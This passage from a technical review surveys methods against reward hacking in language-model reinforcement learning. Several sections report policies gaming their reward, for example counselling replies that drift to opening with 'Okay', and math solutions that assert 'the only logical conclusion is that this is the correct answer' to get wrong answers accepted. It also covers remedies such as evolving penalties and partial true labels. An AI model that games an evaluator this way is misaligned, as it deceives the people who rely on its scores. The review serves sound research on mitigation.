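Two reinforcement learning studies offer a loose parallel. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents overfit to early experience and then fail to learn from later evidence. Periodically resetting part of the agent improved its performance on video games and simulated control tasks. Qiao, Lyu and Li (2023), in *Mind the Model, Not the Agent*, found that when agents train inside a learned simulator, resetting the simulator helps but resetting the agent makes performance worse. The simulator's role is similar to a reward model's, since the agent trains against its output.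 But a reset simulator is retrained on records of the real environment's behaviour, which are outside labels.

No published study appears to have compared a reward model that was reset between rounds with one that continued training. The case for resetting reward models therefore rests on results from other kinds of model and on the arithmetic above.

### Retraining on the exploits that the policy found

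Developers can also train the reward model on the exploits directly instead of resetting its weights. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, using a policy that acts as a clinical counsellor. Their reward model was an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists. The policy's score from this model rose throughout 200 steps of training, but its score on MindEval, a benchmark of mental health conversations that served as the gold reward, peaked at 3.69 and then averaged 3.39 over the last 50 steps. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 per cent.

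Their main method leaves the reward model unchanged and corrects its scores during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's responses with their scores and describes unwanted habits that the reward model seems to reward. A smaller model checks every response for these habits, and the response loses half a point for each one found. With these penalties, the benchmark score peaked at 3.92 and averaged 3.84 at the end.

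This procedure also produced a list of exploits with examples, which Baldo and colleagues used to retrain the reward model. For each prompt, they chose a preferred response that showed none of the listed exploits and scored in the old reward model's top quarter. They paired it with a response that showed at least one exploit. They added the resulting pairs, about 15,000, to the original 30,000 or so.

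The retrained reward model was no safer. When Baldo and colleagues trained a policy against it, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, and the habits the language model listed during this run were mostly new. The reward model's test accuracy had barely changed, from 78.48 to 78.61 per cent, so the usual test did not reveal the old exploits or the new ones.

The way Baldo and colleagues built the pairs may have contributed. A response with an unlisted exploit worth 4 points would nearly always reach the old model's top quarter, which an ordinary response reaches one time in four. If 1 per cent of responses carried such an exploit, about 4 per cent of the preferred ones would. The new pairs could then train the reward model to score the listed habits lower and the unlisted ones slightly higher. They did not test this.

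A simpler reading is that retraining removes particular errors while the policy's search finds others. Gao and colleagues' estimate of the value of fresh labels implies the same, since each new proxy in their calculation lets the policy gain some more gold reward before that proxy also fails. The retraining experiment covers only one round on one task. Its new pairs came from a judging model and the old reward model's scores, so it does not show what the same number of human comparisons would have achieved.

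### True answers for a few prompts

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a policy on a quantity very close to confidence. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, wrote solutions to grade-school math problems. An evaluating model then received each solution with the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the log probability it gave to "Yes". In the basic version, the policy was also the evaluating model.

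Accuracy rose from about 30 to over 90 per cent, almost exactly as it did with true answers. When Rentschler and Roberts trained for much longer, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept increasing. The solutions became formulaic, repeated their final answer, or asserted that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Such phrases led the evaluator to accept wrong solutions. Its stated probability rose as its accuracy fell, as the claim requires. The experiment does not test the claim itself, because it does not compare confident verdicts with doubtful ones at any given moment.

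Accuracy also peaked and then declined with two other evaluators, SmolLM3 and Gemma-3, whose weights never changed. A weight reset only restores a model's original weights, so this result is also evidence that resets are not a complete remedy.

Rentschler and Roberts next used four evaluators, the policy itself and three fixed models from other developers, and averaged the logarithms of their probabilities. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the plain average is 0.68, but averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of 0.29. One very low probability therefore removes most of the reward, much as it does when developers take the lowest score in an ensemble. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed. The policy had found templates that most of the evaluators rated highly. An ensemble's own scores cannot reveal an error its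 members share, and the policy found such an error through ordinary training.

Giving the evaluator the true answers to some of the problems did work. Accuracy stayed stable over the long run when 10 per cent of the evaluation prompts contained the true answer, and declined slightly when 1 per cent did. The training set of grade-school problems has about 7,500 examples, so 1 per cent is roughly 75 known answers.

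Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor the evaluator's standard of correctness. The training rule may also play a part, because a solution again earns credit only relative to the average for its problem, here over six solutions. If all six use phrases that the evaluator rewards highly, their credits are close to zero and the policy learns almost nothing from that problem. On a problem with a known answer, the evaluator might give three right solutions a reward of −0.1 each and three wrong ones −7 (invented values), so each right solution gets a credit of 3.45 and each wrong one −3.45. A few known answers could thus supply most of the learning signal once the exploit has made the other rewards uninformative.

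### Choosing which labels to buy

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied outside labels in the setting where Shafayat and colleagues had seen a policy collapse after training on its own majority votes. They trained three sizes of Qwen3 on the same DAPO set of competition problems, using true answers, majority-vote labels, or majority-vote labels with the wrong ones *masked*, so that the policy learned nothing from those problems. With all the majority-vote labels, the policy's accuracy rose briefly and then fell steeply, and the labels had been getting less accurate before the fall. With the wrong labels masked, training remained stable.

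Shafayat and colleagues also prevented collapse by using stored labels, even though some of those labels must have been wrong. Collapse therefore seems to require both wrong labels and a policy that can change its labels by changing its answers.

Masking needs the true answer to every problem, so it diagnoses the collapse without being a practical remedy. Wang and colleagues therefore asked which true answers are most worth buying. Their selection score measures how much a true answer would change what the policy learns from a problem. The training rule turns the rewards of the G solutions to a problem into credits,

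A_i = (r_i − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

If A is the list of credits under the true answer and Ã the list under the majority answer, the score is the distance between the two lists:

s = √( Σ (A_i − Ã_i)² ).

Suppose the policy writes eight solutions and five agree on a wrong answer. The score then depends on how many of the other three are right:

| Right solutions among the other three | Score s |
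|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 5.7 |

With three right solutions, the majority label rewards exactly the solutions that the true answer would penalize. Wang and colleagues prove that a higher score lowers the upper limit on how well the two learning signals can agree. In the simplest case, the cosine of the angle between the two training updates is 1 − s² / 2G. The cosine is −0.75 with two right solutions and −1 with three, so the wrong label pushes the policy mostly or entirely in the wrong direction.

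The score is zero if the majority answer is right. It is also zero if all eight solutions give the same wrong answer, because they then all get the same reward under either label and none gains credit over another. The rule therefore never uses a label on a unanimous error. This makes sense for training on votes, where a unanimous label gives no training signal, but it leaves the most confident errors uncorrected.

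Computing the score requires the true answer, so a developer has to predict the score before obtaining that answer. Wang and colleagues train two small classifiers on signals such as solution length, the spread of answers and the policy's internal states. One classifier estimates whether the majority answer is right, and the policy trains on the labels that look most reliable. For the remaining problems, the other classifier estimates the probability of each possible number of right minority solutions, which gives the expected score. In the example, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for zero, one and two right solutions give an expected score of 3.9. The method obtains true answers for the problems with the highest expected scores and drops the rest. Those answers also become training data for the classifiers.

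The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, with true answers for 20 per cent of the problems where the row says so:

| Labels used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Majority votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20% true, chosen at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20% true, chosen by the spread of answers | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
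| 20% true, chosen by the actual score | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| 20% true, chosen by the predicted score, unreliable labels dropped | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All true | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

The full method closed between 55 and 88 per cent of the gap between majority votes and complete labelling. On the smallest model, it matched complete labelling with 40 per cent of the answers. Obtaining the same number of answers at random gave no measurable improvement. Choosing problems on which the policy's answers varied most, a standard way to pick examples for labelling, did no better.

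Much of the benefit came from discarding labels. The random, uncertainty-based and actual-score selections all kept majority votes for the other 80 per cent of the problems, and each did better when Wang and colleagues removed those votes and trained on the outside labels alone. Selecting by the actual score left wrong majority votes in the training data, which is why the method that only predicted the score could beat it.

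True answers for a random 20 per cent of the problems failed here, while 1 per cent was nearly enough for Rentschler and Roberts. Problem difficulty may explain some of the difference. A true answer teaches the policy something only if at least one of the policy's solutions is right, since otherwise they all get the same reward. The policy usually gets at least one right on grade-school problems but often gets none right on competition problems. The rewards also differ, because Rentschler and Roberts used an evaluator's judgement of each solution instead of a vote.

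The selection score is different for a Bradley-Terry reward model. A label that the model gives confidence c pulls on the score gap with strength 1 − c, and the opposite label would pull the other way with strength c. Correcting a wrong label therefore changes the total pull by (1 − c) + c = 1, so correcting a confident error in the reward model's training data has as much effect as correcting a doubtful one, unlike with a unanimous vote. A developer with a small budget should then label the kept pairs most likely to be wrong. This requires an error estimate that doesn't come from the reward model's scores. One candidate is a classifier trained on earlier outside labels, like the one Wang and colleagues use.

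### What the remedies cost and where they were tried

| Remedy | Extra cost | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum share of true labels per batch (Arazo and colleagues) | Almost none | Classifying pictures |
| Restart before each round (Cascante-Bonilla and colleagues; Rejmund and Lemasson) | A full training run per round, which took minutes in all for the detector | Classifying pictures; calibrating a detector |
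| Retraining on listed exploits (Baldo and colleagues) | 15,000 machine-labelled pairs, a retrained reward model and a new policy run | Clinical counselling |
| Penalties written during training (Baldo and colleagues) | A judging model's check of every response | Clinical counselling; creative writing |
| True answers shown to the evaluator (Rentschler and Roberts) | Known answers for 1 to 10 per cent of prompts | Grade-school mathematics |
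| True answers chosen by expected correction (Wang and colleagues) | Known answers for 20 per cent of problems, about 3,500 per pass | Competition mathematics; logic puzzles |

The two trials with true answers had the clearest successes, but their tasks had short answers that a program could check against the true ones. For counselling or open-ended advice, an outside label is a person's judgement of two long responses, which costs far more and is sometimes wrong. Baldo and colleagues avoid that expense by using other language models as the outside source for their penalties, so their method depends on those models not sharing the reward model's biases.

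None of these experiments ran the complete self-training loop with a confidence filter, but a modest number of outside labels would be enough to test it. In the worked example with 1 per cent exploits and a bonus of 4, 29 per cent of the kept pairs and 0.5 per cent of the discarded ones are wrongly labelled in favour of an exploit. If people judged 200 pairs from each group, the uncertainty would be about 3 points for the first figure and half a point for the second, so the difference would be clear. With a bonus of 1 the shares are 4.4 and 1.4 per cent, and about 500 judged pairs from each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That is far fewer than the 100,000 pairs that Afrin and Shihab estimate for a useful certificate, because the test only has to compare two shares, not bound the error of every response.
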